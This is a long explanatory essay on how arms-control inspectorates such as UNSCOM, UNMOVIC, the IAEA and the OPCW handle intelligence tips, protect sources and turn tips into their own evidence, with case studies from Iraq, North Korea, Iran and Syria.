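American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and had thought discovery unlikely. Yet by his account some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts when U-2s flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted his message to Tehran and asked the Americans about it in May 1997, apparently without getting an answer.

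UNSCOM's inspections had already stopped when the reports appeared. Its staff had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to have them back. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM in again, because Iraq had long claimed that its inspectors were spies and could now quote American newspapers. Butler reportedly said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Inspectors who had nothing to do with the antennas lost credibility along with those who did.

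### UNMOVIC's one-way rule

In March 1999 a UN Security Council panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim proposed instead that the inspectorate's substantive relationship with intelligence suppliers should be "one-way only", although the two sides could still talk to clarify a tip. The panel wanted clear procedures for receiving, storing and reading sensitive information, and it expected governments to supply more of it as they came to trust the organisation's security. It also wanted the UN to employ more of the staff directly. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* linked this last proposal to the spying reports.

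The Council created UNMOVIC that December. Its organisational plan, issued the following April (United Nations, 2000), put most of the staff on UN contracts under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Specialists who joined for single inspections also had to complete UNMOVIC's training and sign UN contracts. Governments could provide experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. A UN contract determines who pays an inspector and who can dismiss him, but he may still have contacts at home and hopes about where to work next, so the number of people who read a tip still matters.

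In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (June 2000), Blix said that one officer would receive all intelligence and that only he and that officer would have the right to see it. He refused to take any until he had appointed the officer. He wanted an experienced professional because he thought there was almost as much disinformation as good information. If the two of them wanted to use a tip to choose a site or prepare a question, the supplier would decide whether this might endanger its source. Blix said he had worked the same way at the IAEA.

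If the pump works had been a suspected chemical plant, and so within UNMOVIC's remit, the tip would have gone to the intelligence officer, who might have wanted a chemist's opinion on whether the new power line made sense. He would have needed the supplier's permission to show the chemist anything from the tip. If the supplier agreed, the planners could then have received an address and a date without learning where the idea came from. Under the organisational plan, they were already expected to restrict information about the sites and timing of inspections, and the data behind them, to those who needed it.

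Blix was offering foreign suppliers much the same control that the ORCON marging gives the CIA. The careful CIA officer who worries about what inspectors may ask can approve the question in advance. But the arrangement also gives the supplier a veto. If the CIA told Blix about Hall 4 and then refused to let him use the information, he couldn't forget it. If his inspectors later chose the same factory for their own reasons, the CIA might well suspect that he had broken his promise. The permission rule works best if the inspectorate keeps a dated record of what it knew and planned before each tip arrived.

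Limiting tips to a very small circle also causes problems inside the organisation. One officer has to judge tips about missiles, germs and nerve gas, and the specialists who could correct him may not know about the tips. UNMOVIC also separated its operations staff from its analysts to give the analysts time to think. According to its own history, the plan to rotate people between the two branches had major shortcomings in practice. Secrecy about tips can't have made it easier for the branches to share what they knew, though it didn't cause those shortcomings.

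The arrangement was somewhat less strict than "one-way" suggests. Blix accepted that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence suppliers what it was looking for, and a supplier can learn something about the state of an investigation from a list of questions. He later recalled that UNMOVIC had probably also told suppliers whether their tips led to anything. But he ruled out trade. The IAEA Bulletin (2004) quotes him as saying that intelligence services could give inspectors tips on where to look but must understand that there was "no quid pro quo".

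### The case for giving something back

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group whose president, David Albright, had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, thought it would be a mistake to stop inspectors from reporting back to the governments that gave them intelligence. A government that hears what inspectors found can discount a source who is repeatedly wrong and ask for more from one who is right. It also learns whether the inspectors are using its information properly, which encourages it to keep supplying it. The institute argued that such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. When inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, for instance, they routinely asked the country that had made it for more information, and that country could use their findings to prosecute an illegal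 exporter.

*Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the official British inquiry into the war, reports that Blix told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, on 6 February 2003 that intelligence leads had so far produced only one success. A government that trusted its sources on Iraq should have found that alarming. The case also shows the limits of such feedback, since the message reached Blair himself and the war went ahead six weeks later.

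The evidence that suppliers give less when they get nothing back is weak. Under the one-way rule, the Americans still volunteered more site information than UNMOVIC could handle. But Washington badly wanted inspectors to find weapons that winter, and it had to show the Security Council and Congress that it was helping the inspectors. A government with a minor suspicion about a distant country, and no expectation of war, might well share less, as the institute feared.

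The risk of reporting back to an intelligence supplier depends on how much inspectors tell it. If they tell the CIA that its tip about Hall 4 was correct, the CIA learns that its engineer is reliable. If they add a floor plan, photographs and the name of the night supervisor, they are gathering intelligence for the CIA. Even confirmation alone can be dangerous in a crisis, because an air force can use it to decide which building to bomb. American and British aircraft apparently hit several Iraqi missile factories in December 1998, and after that Iraq had a practical reason to worry about what inspectors told those two governments. A sensible compromise would be to tell a supplier whether its tip was correct, but to give it no more detail than the inspectorate gives all its members.

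The rule could not stop a government that supplied intelligence from taking material from the inspectorate. Before the war John Wolf, an American official, showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb that Blix believed could only have come from inside UNMOVIC's office. Wolf wouldn't say how he had got them. MacAskill's *Blix I was a target too* reports that Blix thought either a member of staff had handed them over, which he considered unlikely, or somebody had broken into the secure fax. Blix also said that some people believed the Americans or British had bugged UN offices in New York. According to Arab News, he joked that if so, they could have listened more carefully. He had suspicions in both cases but no proof.

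Dismissal is about the heaviest penalty an international inspectorate can impose on an employee who leaks, and Blix promised to dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Washington Institute, 2009), the former CIA official Rolf Mowatt-Larssen noted that nobody could prosecute IAEA employees for leaking sensitive intelligence. An officer lent by a government usually remains subject to his own country's secrecy laws, so a supplier of intelligence may trust him more. Mowatt-Larssen proposed that governments lend intelligence officers to the IAEA for a small unit of its own, which would include people who penetrate the nuclear black market. He thought the objections were political rather than practical. After UNSCOM, though, the political objection is rather serious, because any country that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite the unit as a reason.

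### Break-ins and leaks

Carnegie and Carson interviewed officials at several international organisations and found that sensitive information rarely leaked. They give several reasons. Staff in these offices tend to develop a culture that rewards discretion, as central bankers do. Governments usually brief only a few people they have vetted. Small organisations with a narrow task also keep secrets better than the sprawling UN bureaucracy in New York, where most diplomats assume that American intelligence reads their messages. One organisation had built a separate secure computer system for sensitive technical details.

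This evidence is useful, but officials who run a secrecy system have an interest in describing it as sound, and they can count only the leaks they know about. Their count would miss a foreign service that read the files undetected for ten years. The official who expected a few governments to get into his organisation's systems was allowing for this kind of loss.

The best-documented attempt took place in The Hague in April 2018. Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians who had parked a hire car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for intercepting wifi traffic. The Dutch expelled the men at once. That October they published photographs of the equipment and the men's diplomatic passports, and identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. American prosecutors charged the four men and three others.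 Russia called the trip routine. No court has tested the charges, but the physical evidence makes the Russian explanation hard to believe. The Dutch showed that they had interrupted an attempt, but not whether these men or any earlier team had read OPCW files.

The timing suggests why the OPCW was a target. The day before the Dutch acted, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, an attack Britain blamed on Russia. OPCW inspectors were also about to investigate a reported chemical attack at Douma in Syria, a Russian ally. So an intruder may be the accused state itself or an ally that can pass on what it reads.

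The OPCW's most damaging known leak, however, came from people who had worked there. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment that disagreed with the official findings on Douma appeared online, and other documents followed. An investigation for the organisation concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters regarded them as whistle-blowers with a legitimate scientific complaint. Whether or not the leak was justified, it shows supplier states that an inspector who is angry enough may publish what he has seen, and that no firewall will prevent it.

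In 2012, hackers calling themselves Parastoo posted the contact details of outside experts who worked with the IAEA, and the agency confirmed that the details had been stolen from an old server. Iran's access to confidential papers was much more serious. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that Iran had obtained secret IAEA documents in the 2000s, circulated them among senior officials and used them to prepare cover stories for the agency's questions. There was reason for caution about this evidence, which came from Middle Eastern intelligence officials and from Iranian files that Israel had taken from Tehran. But the agency later reached the central conclusion itself. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that Iran had clearly had agency documents, and that this went back some years.

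That Iran had the documents is therefore about as well established as such a claim can be. How it got them is less clear. They could have come from a hacked computer, a staff member, or another government that held legitimate copies. Having some confidential papers also does not show that Iran had read a supplier's tip, but a state that knows the inspectors' private doubts can work out a good deal about what others have told them.

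In the same month, Iran accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel. Iranian media published documents that they said came from a large haul of captured Israeli files. They claimed the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated, and that Grossi had coordinated with Israeli officials. The accusation became more prominent after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

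The published papers did not prove this. A government that releases documents about its enemy chooses which ones to release, and outsiders could not examine the originals. Even a genuine Israeli list of scientists would not show that the IAEA had supplied it. The Security Council itself had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who led Iran's weapons work, in a sanctions resolution in 2007, thirteen years before his assassination. Israel also had Iran's own nuclear archive and spies in the country. Still, the accusation did some of the same damage as a proven leak. UNSCOM's history makes the accusation easier to believe, and an inspectorate can't easily disprove it without disclosing files it has promised to keep confidential.

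### When an imperfect vault is good enough

Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation doesn't need perfect secrecy, because a state will share a tip whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. How much harm imperfect secrecy prevents depends on who gains access to the tip.

For example, suppose a government values an inspection at 40 points and would suffer 100 points of harm if it published the underlying intelligence. If the intelligence is a satellite photograph, perhaps 10 of those 100 points come from the inspected state moving its equipment, and the other 90 from the rest of the world learning how good the camera is. If three capable states break into the vault, and they account for 20 of those 90 points, the government still gains by sharing the photograph. If the inspected state gets in as well, the harm rises to 30 points, which is still less than the 40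 the inspection is worth.

The engineer's report is different because perhaps 95 of the 100 points of harm come from the security police in his own country reading it and arresting him. Fifty other governments could read the report and do him little harm, provided they kept it to themselves. If the inspected state has a 10 per cent chance of reading it, the expected harm from that is 9.5 points, and the government should share the report. Above about 42 per cent, the expected harm exceeds the 40 points that the inspection is worth.

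The supplier can't know that percentage. It may know that the inspected state has skilled hackers or a national on the inspectorate's staff, but a successful intruder tries to leave no trace. The inspectorate can't offer much reassurance either, because a secretly copied file looks the same as an untouched one. A careful supplier will therefore write any report that rests on a human source as though the inspected state would read it, or brief one or two people orally and leave them nothing in writing.

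## How nuclear inspectors turn a tip into their own evidence

The CIA's sanitised report on the pump works is only a lead, because proof has to convince people who will never see the report and may distrust the government that wrote it. The IAEA tries to replace a tip, piece by piece, with things its own staff have read, photographed or measured. The board member from Ghana can accept a laboratory's analysis of dust from Hall 4 without having any opinion of the CIA. If this works, the finding will stand even if the supplier withdraws the tip or turns out to have lied about its source.

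The fullest account of the procedure is the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which the agency wrote after member states asked for more detail about its methods. The document uses "third-party information" to mean anything that a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state. This includes intelligence and notices from governments that they have refused to export nuclear equipment. Both the document and the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* page describe third-party information as "a very small part" of the information available to the agency.

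In 2014 the agency was receiving around 700,000 accounting entries a year on nuclear material, along with about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. A four-sentence tip about a pump factory is tiny by comparison, but it can matter more than its length suggests because none of those accounting entries would mention the factory's Hall 4. The same document reports that third-party information has led the agency to question several states about whether their declarations were correct and complete.

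### From the tip to a question

Suppose a tip reaches Vienna about a state that has both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The few people cleared to read it must decide whether to pursue it. According to the IAEA document, specialists judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter concerns safeguards. A centrifuge expert might ask whether a pump factory has suitable workshops and whether the new power line is the right size. The agency has found some third-party information accurate and some "lacking in credibility", but it gives no figures for either.

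If the tip survives, a "state evaluation group" compares it with what the state has declared. The agency has one of these groups for every state with a safeguards agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that these agreements require governments to declare their entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must also declare any place where it assembles centrifuges, even if there is no uranium there. An undeclared pump factory that may be about to assemble centrifuges is an inconsistency that the agency can pursue.

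The tip about Hall 4 may not describe a violation yet, depending on which reporting rule applies to the country. An older rule required a state to send the design of a new plant 180 days before any nuclear material arrived, so a government could legally build most of an enrichment plant before telling anyone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the modified rule, which requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. In 2009 Iran argued that the older rule still applied to it and that it had therefore reported the plant near Qom on time. The agency disagreed.

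The team then looks for evidence that doesn't come from the supplier. In 2014 the agency had contracts with about 20 commercial satellite companies and subscribed to databases of news and scientific papers. It can buy a satellite photograph without anyone's permission. If the photograph shows the new power line, the agency can present it to the inspected state or the board without mentioning the tip.

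A report that seems to support the tip may come from the same source. The agency receives around 150 reports a year of refused nuclear-related purchases, and one might record that a firm in the same city tried to buy frequency converters. That report also comes from a government, which may have stopped the sale because the CIA had told it about the pump works. If so, the report and the tip both go back to the engineer and count as one piece of evidence.

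Before it requests access to a location, the agency normally has to ask the state for an explanation. According to the 2014 document, the first step in every follow-up is to contact the state directly, and in most cases the concern is then resolved. Article 69 of the standard safeguards agreement entitles the agency to clarification of the state's reports on request. Under Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, the agency must give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

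This is fair to the accused state but can be uncomfortable for the country that supplied the intelligence. A letter could ask about the power line without mentioning centrifuges, but a vague letter is likely to get a vague reply, and a state can reasonably complain that it can't answer an accusation it hasn't heard. The IAEA (2025) reported that when it questioned Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear work, it also gave Iran detailed information on which it had based its questions.

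### Getting into the building

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency can ask for "complementary access" under the Additional Protocol, usually with 24 hours' notice. At an undeclared place like the pump works, inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples. They may look around or use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open. The state may shield commercial or military secrets from them. If it can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for example by letting them take samples next door.

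In a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency has to rely on a special inspection. Article 73 of the standard agreement permits one when the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the agency to do its job. Under Article 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and inspectors can enter additional places only with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, Article 18 lets the board decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it. The agreement doesn't allow inspectors to enter by force, but if the agency still can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, Article 19 lets the board report the state to the Security Council.

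Environmental sampling makes a short visit worthwhile. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over benches, ventilation ducts and window sills, then seals it in a bag. Handling uranium scatters particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle in cracks and are extremely hard to remove. A laboratory can measure the isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in a single particle. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most nuclear power stations up to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually about 90 per cent, so the measurement shows whether the uranium was enriched, and how far. Uranium-236 hardly occurs in nature, so its presence means some of the uranium has been inside a reactor.

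The agency compares the particles with the processes the state has declared at that place. If they don't match, staff first check for a mislabelled bag, a laboratory error or contamination from another sample, and then raise the mismatch with the state.

Inspectors had an early success at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that an Iranian exile group had named publicly in February 2003. Iran refused for months to allow sampling there and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors took samples in August, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

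At the pump works, however, the inspectors might arrive before the centrifuges start running. There may be no uranium in Hall 4 yet, so clean samples would not clear the factory. An expert could learn far more from the concrete bases, which is why the right to look around after an inconclusive result matters. Waiting for uranium to arrive would produce better samples, but by then the state would have a working enrichment plant.

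Whatever the inspectors find goes into the team's assessment of the state. Senior staff and an internal committee review the assessment, and the director general reports the agency's conclusions to the 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its agreement.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and in May the government sent the IAEA its first declaration. The declaration listed about 90 grams of plutonium, a small fraction of what a bomb needs. North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium in a single run in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

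Inspectors made six visits between May 1992 and February 1993. They wiped surfaces in the plant where the plutonium had been extracted, and sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. The results contradicted the declaration in two ways.

The dates were wrong. Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then begins to build up again, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the extraction took place. If λ is the decay rate of plutonium-241 (about 0.048 a year) and t the number of years since extraction, then, to a close approximation:

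americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1

After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. A good laboratory can easily tell these ratios apart. The samples pointed to at least three runs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also didn't match the mix in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match, so there had to be more plutonium, more waste or both that the inspectors hadn't seen. The samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

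The United States had meanwhile given the agency satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that might hold the missing waste. One was a building near the extraction plant. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which workmen later buried, and trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. The other appeared to be an older waste store that had been covered with soil and newly planted trees around the time inspections began. Inspectors briefly visited the building in September 1992. They saw a single-storey military workshop, and their hosts denied that anything was below it.

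The agency asked for proper access to both places, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Blix, who still headed the agency, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. Later that month the board met in closed session and saw the American photographs, apparently the first time the agency had shown its board such intelligence. On 25 February the board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors without delay.

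Measurements of samples that the inspectors had collected themselves showed that the declaration was false, and would have done so without the American satellite photographs of Yongbyon. They also supplied the legal ground for a special inspection, because Article 73 makes such an inspection depend on whether the state's own information and explanations are adequate. The photographs were the inspectors' only guide to where to look for the waste, and the only evidence that someone had tried to hide it.

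The photographs alone would have made a weak case. A half-buried building with trenches leading to it might well be a military workshop, and North Korea had some reason to say that the agency was relying on an enemy's word. But it was much harder to explain why a workshop had appeared beside a plant whose waste didn't match its plutonium.

The agency was still not fully independent, because it did not yet have its own laboratory for such tiny traces and American laboratories did some of the analysis. A suspicious board member could point out that the government behind the tip had also helped to test the samples. But other laboratories could in principle have repeated the analysis, which is not possible with a spy's report.

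The photographs revealed something about American cameras to board members unfriendly to the United States, among them China and Libya. Washington evidently thought this worthwhile, but North Korea still didn't let the inspectors in. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with China and Libya against, to find North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

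North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how the reactor had run. That October, an agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme but postponed the special inspection for years. The agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and inspectors never examined the two sites properly. The agency established that North Korea had lied but never found out how much plutonium the country had hidden.

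### Turquzabad

The agency received the photographs of Yongbyon in confidence, but Israel went public about a warehouse in Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. On 27 September 2018 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a map and a picture of the warehouse. He said Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material there and was already clearing it out, and he urged inspectors to go at once. Iranian media visited and reported that the site was a carpet-cleaning business. A few days later Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, replied without naming Israel that his inspectors did not take information from anyone at face value. They went to Turquzabad in February 2019.

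By then the shipping containers that had stood in the yard were gone. Commercial satellite pictures showed them leaving during the summer, before Netanyahu's speech. Iran may have moved them because he had announced in April that Israeli agents had stolen its archive of weapons documents from another warehouse in Tehran. The later speech still gave Iran more than four months to clean the ground before anyone took a sample.

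A confidential tip in the spring might have worked better, because Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could have asked for access with a day's notice and might have found the containers in place. It isn't public whether Israel knew about the warehouse by then. Netanyahu was also trying to discredit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and a confidential briefing in Vienna would have done little to help him do that.

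Publicity also put the agency in an awkward position, because it would have seemed to take orders from Israel if it had sent inspectors the next morning, or to protect Iran if it had never sent them. But as at Qom, inspectors could ask about the site without exposing a secret source.

The samples contained particles of natural uranium that the agency described as "of anthropogenic origin". Space War, in a report on similar particles in Syria, quotes the agency's explanation that such uranium was "produced as a result of chemical processing". Further analysis found particles with an altered mix of isotopes, including low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236. These resembled particles that inspectors had found on imported centrifuge parts elsewhere in Iran.

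Even if Netanyahu had invented every detail about the warehouse, Iran would still have had to explain the processed uranium at an address it had never declared. Iran has suggested that a saboteur could have put it there. The samples can't rule this out, because someone with the right material could have scattered it before February 2019. But a saboteur would have needed to match several kinds of particle, and sabotage doesn't explain why so many containers left the site that summer. The agency didn't find Iran's explanations credible.

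The particles prove less than Israel claimed. They show that uranium, or equipment contaminated with it, was at the site, but not how much uranium there was, what it was for or where it went. Inspectors could have learned much of that from the containers, so their loss was probably more serious than the cleaning of the yard.

Turquzabad was one of four undeclared places that the IAEA investigated from 2019. In 2020 inspectors also took samples at Varamin and at a site the agency called "Marivan", after Iran had kept them out for months, and the agency reported processed uranium at both. At the fourth, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil about fifteen years earlier, and the agency saw no value in a visit. In 2023 it dropped its remaining questions about the uranium at Marivan after Iran offered the possible explanation that the particles came from equipment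 at an old mine.

The other three remained unexplained. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a comprehensive assessment that the board had requested, concluded on 31 May 2025 that they had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the board adopted a resolution, based on this assessment, that found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA (2025) resolution noted that the agency could not determine whether the nuclear material from these places had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or was "still outside of Safeguards". Iran had "retained unknown nuclear material and/or heavily contaminated equipment" at Turquzabad, according to the passage quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

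Iran rejected the finding. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from its Permanent Mission argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that its nuclear programme was peaceful. The particles don't show Iran building a bomb in 2025, and the agency dated the structured programme to more than twenty years earlier. But the safeguards agreement required Iran to declare nuclear material whatever its purpose, so the absence of a current weapons programme doesn't refute the finding.

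### What the agency can check in Iran now

The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 began the day after the board's resolution. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's suspension of cooperation became law on 2 July. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. On 19 November, Grossi told the board that inspectors had gone back to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

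Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Commercial satellite pictures that the agency had bought showed vehicles regularly coming and going around the entrance. On 6 February 2026 the agency wrote to Iran describing what it had seen and asking to check the uranium. According to the IAEA report of June 2026, Iran replied the same day that military attacks had hit the complex, and maintained that continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. No intelligence service appears in this account. The agency drew its own conclusion from the pictures but couldn't get access to the uranium.

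The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. On 1–3 June inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr, the only declared Iranian site they had reached in the period covered by the June report. They went back in September. Iran has 19 other declared facilities elsewhere, including a new enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the agency doesn't know.

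The agency also can't say what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the attacks of June 2025, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to bomb grade. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency repeated that it could not rule out that some of Iran's declared material had been diverted. The agency lacks the information to rule this out, but it hasn't reached a finding that material was diverted, and Iran denies seeking a bomb.

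The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Grossi has proposed that Iran readmit inspectors in small technical steps. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi answered that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

If the agency received a new tip about a hidden workshop in Iran, it could therefore complete only part of the procedure for now. It could check whether the tip was plausible, buy satellite images and write to Tehran. It has had no complementary access in Iran since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It could still ask for a special inspection, but a government that keeps inspectors out of its declared enrichment plants is unlikely to let them into an undeclared one. A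 supplier with an engineer to protect has reason to withhold the tip, because a question to Tehran could expose him without getting inspectors any samples.

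## Named accusers and unnamed informants in chemical inspections

Arms control agreements generally permit states to share intelligence with inspectorates, as Acton notes, but whether the state supplying it can stay anonymous depends partly on which procedure it uses. When the IAEA asks a government about an undeclared workshop, it asks in its own name, so the state that supplied the tip can remain unnamed. Chemical inspectors worked much the same way in Syria. But the challenge inspection, the strongest tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires a government to identify itself as the accuser.

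### Requesting a challenge inspection

Suppose the engineer's factory makes pesticides instead of pumps, and he has seen workmen fitting out Hall 4 to produce nerve agent. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspected state must allow the inspection, but only another member can request one. The OPCW's director-general therefore can't order it himself after reading a tip.

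The United States would send its request to the director-general and to the Executive Council, whose 41 members supervise the OPCW's work. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request must identify the country, the point where inspectors will enter it, the size and type of the site, and the American observer who will go along. It must also describe the suspected violation and give "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen". The word "appropriate" gives Washington some discretion, so it could include a satellite photograph and leave out the engineer, though a request with little evidence is easier to attack as an abuse of the procedure.

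The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A few allies of the accused therefore can't block the inspection. An IAEA special inspection is much easier to block, because a board majority has to support the demand for access.

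The location can follow later than the rest of the request, so the Council need not know it at the start. After that the inspected state has a fair amount of time. These are the outer limits for an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry:

| Time | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state receives the request and the location |
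| 12 hours after | It starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | It accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | It has brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after | It lets them inside |

Five days can therefore pass between the warning and the moment inspectors first see inside Hall 4, and nobody has to record what leaves the site during the first 24 hours. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can watch the exits and take air and soil samples just outside it. They can examine departing lorries, within limits, but not people or private cars. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Some types of declared plant must admit inspectors much sooner.

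Inside, the state can cover equipment and switch off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers up has nothing to do with the accusation. A team that knows about Hall 4 can still do useful work under these rules, but one that knows only about the factory might pick the wrong buildings.

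### Why the accuser must give its name

The inspected state receives the request itself. Blacking out the accuser's name would not work, because several other rules depend on knowing it. No citizen of the requesting state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state's observer arrives at the same point of entry as the inspectors and may talk to his embassy throughout, and the inspectors tell him what they are finding. The inspected state can refuse to admit him, but the final report must record the refusal.

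Afterwards the director-general sends the report to every member, along with the requesting state's own assessment of it. The Council then considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. A state that makes false accusations therefore risks a penalty, which helps protect countries from harassment. They can reasonably want that protection before they agree to inspections anywhere at short notice. But the process is harder for a government whose evidence comes from an informant, such as an engineer, because defending the request could expose the informant.

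The CIA could give its tip to a friendly government and let that government file the request. This might hide the American role, but the other government would need to know enough to risk its own reputation on the claim. The CIA would also have told one more government about its source, and the security police in the engineer's country would still learn from the request that somebody suspected his factory.

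The OPCW's fairly elaborate confidentiality rules don't solve this. The organisation grades documents by sensitivity and gives staff only what they need for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. After a serious breach, the director-general can lift an employee's immunity so that a national court can try him. A commission of members handles disputes about leaks.

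These rules mainly protect the inspected state. Under the convention's Confidentiality Annex, a state can mark information as confidential if it both comes from and concerns that state, as with a chemical company's production process. A tip about another state doesn't meet that test, but the annex protects it if the director-general judges that its disclosure could damage the state it concerns or the working of the convention. The annex doesn't mention damage to the supplier, although a director-general could reasonably argue that exposing suppliers would discourage tips and so damage the working of the convention.

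After a challenge inspection, the detailed information about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that the OPCW's staff keep under safeguards. Other members get a general summary. A building's floor plan might therefore stay in The Hague, though every member state would learn which country made the accusation.

### Why nobody has used it

As far as the public record shows, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. An undisclosed request is very unlikely, because 41 governments would have heard about it at once and all the others afterwards. The OPCW has rehearsed the procedure with volunteer states, and some proposals for inspecting AI developers borrow the idea.

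Fear of exposing intelligence can't fully explain why the United States, Britain and France did not request a challenge inspection in Syria in April 2018. A week after the attack at Douma, they bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an article in an American law journal, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. The three governments were willing to reveal which places they suspected, since they named the targets the same night. They may still have wanted to hide how they knew, but a request can rest on "appropriate" information, and they published much of their reasoning anyway.

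The bigger worry was probably that inspectors would find nothing. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the three targets, a research centre at Barzah in Damascus, under a separate Council decision, and had reported no breach of the convention there. If a challenge inspection had produced the same result, Syria would have presented it as an acquittal. A government that openly accuses another looks careless or dishonest if inspectors find nothing, even if the accused spent five days emptying the building. A supplier that removes details to protect its source also makes it more likely that inspectors will miss what they came for.

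Members also have less drastic ways to raise a suspicion. One government can ask another, which must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this right to ask Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. A member can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation, but the Council then tells all members about the request. Governments have raised other doubts in private, where a polite answer may be enough and neither government is embarrassed.

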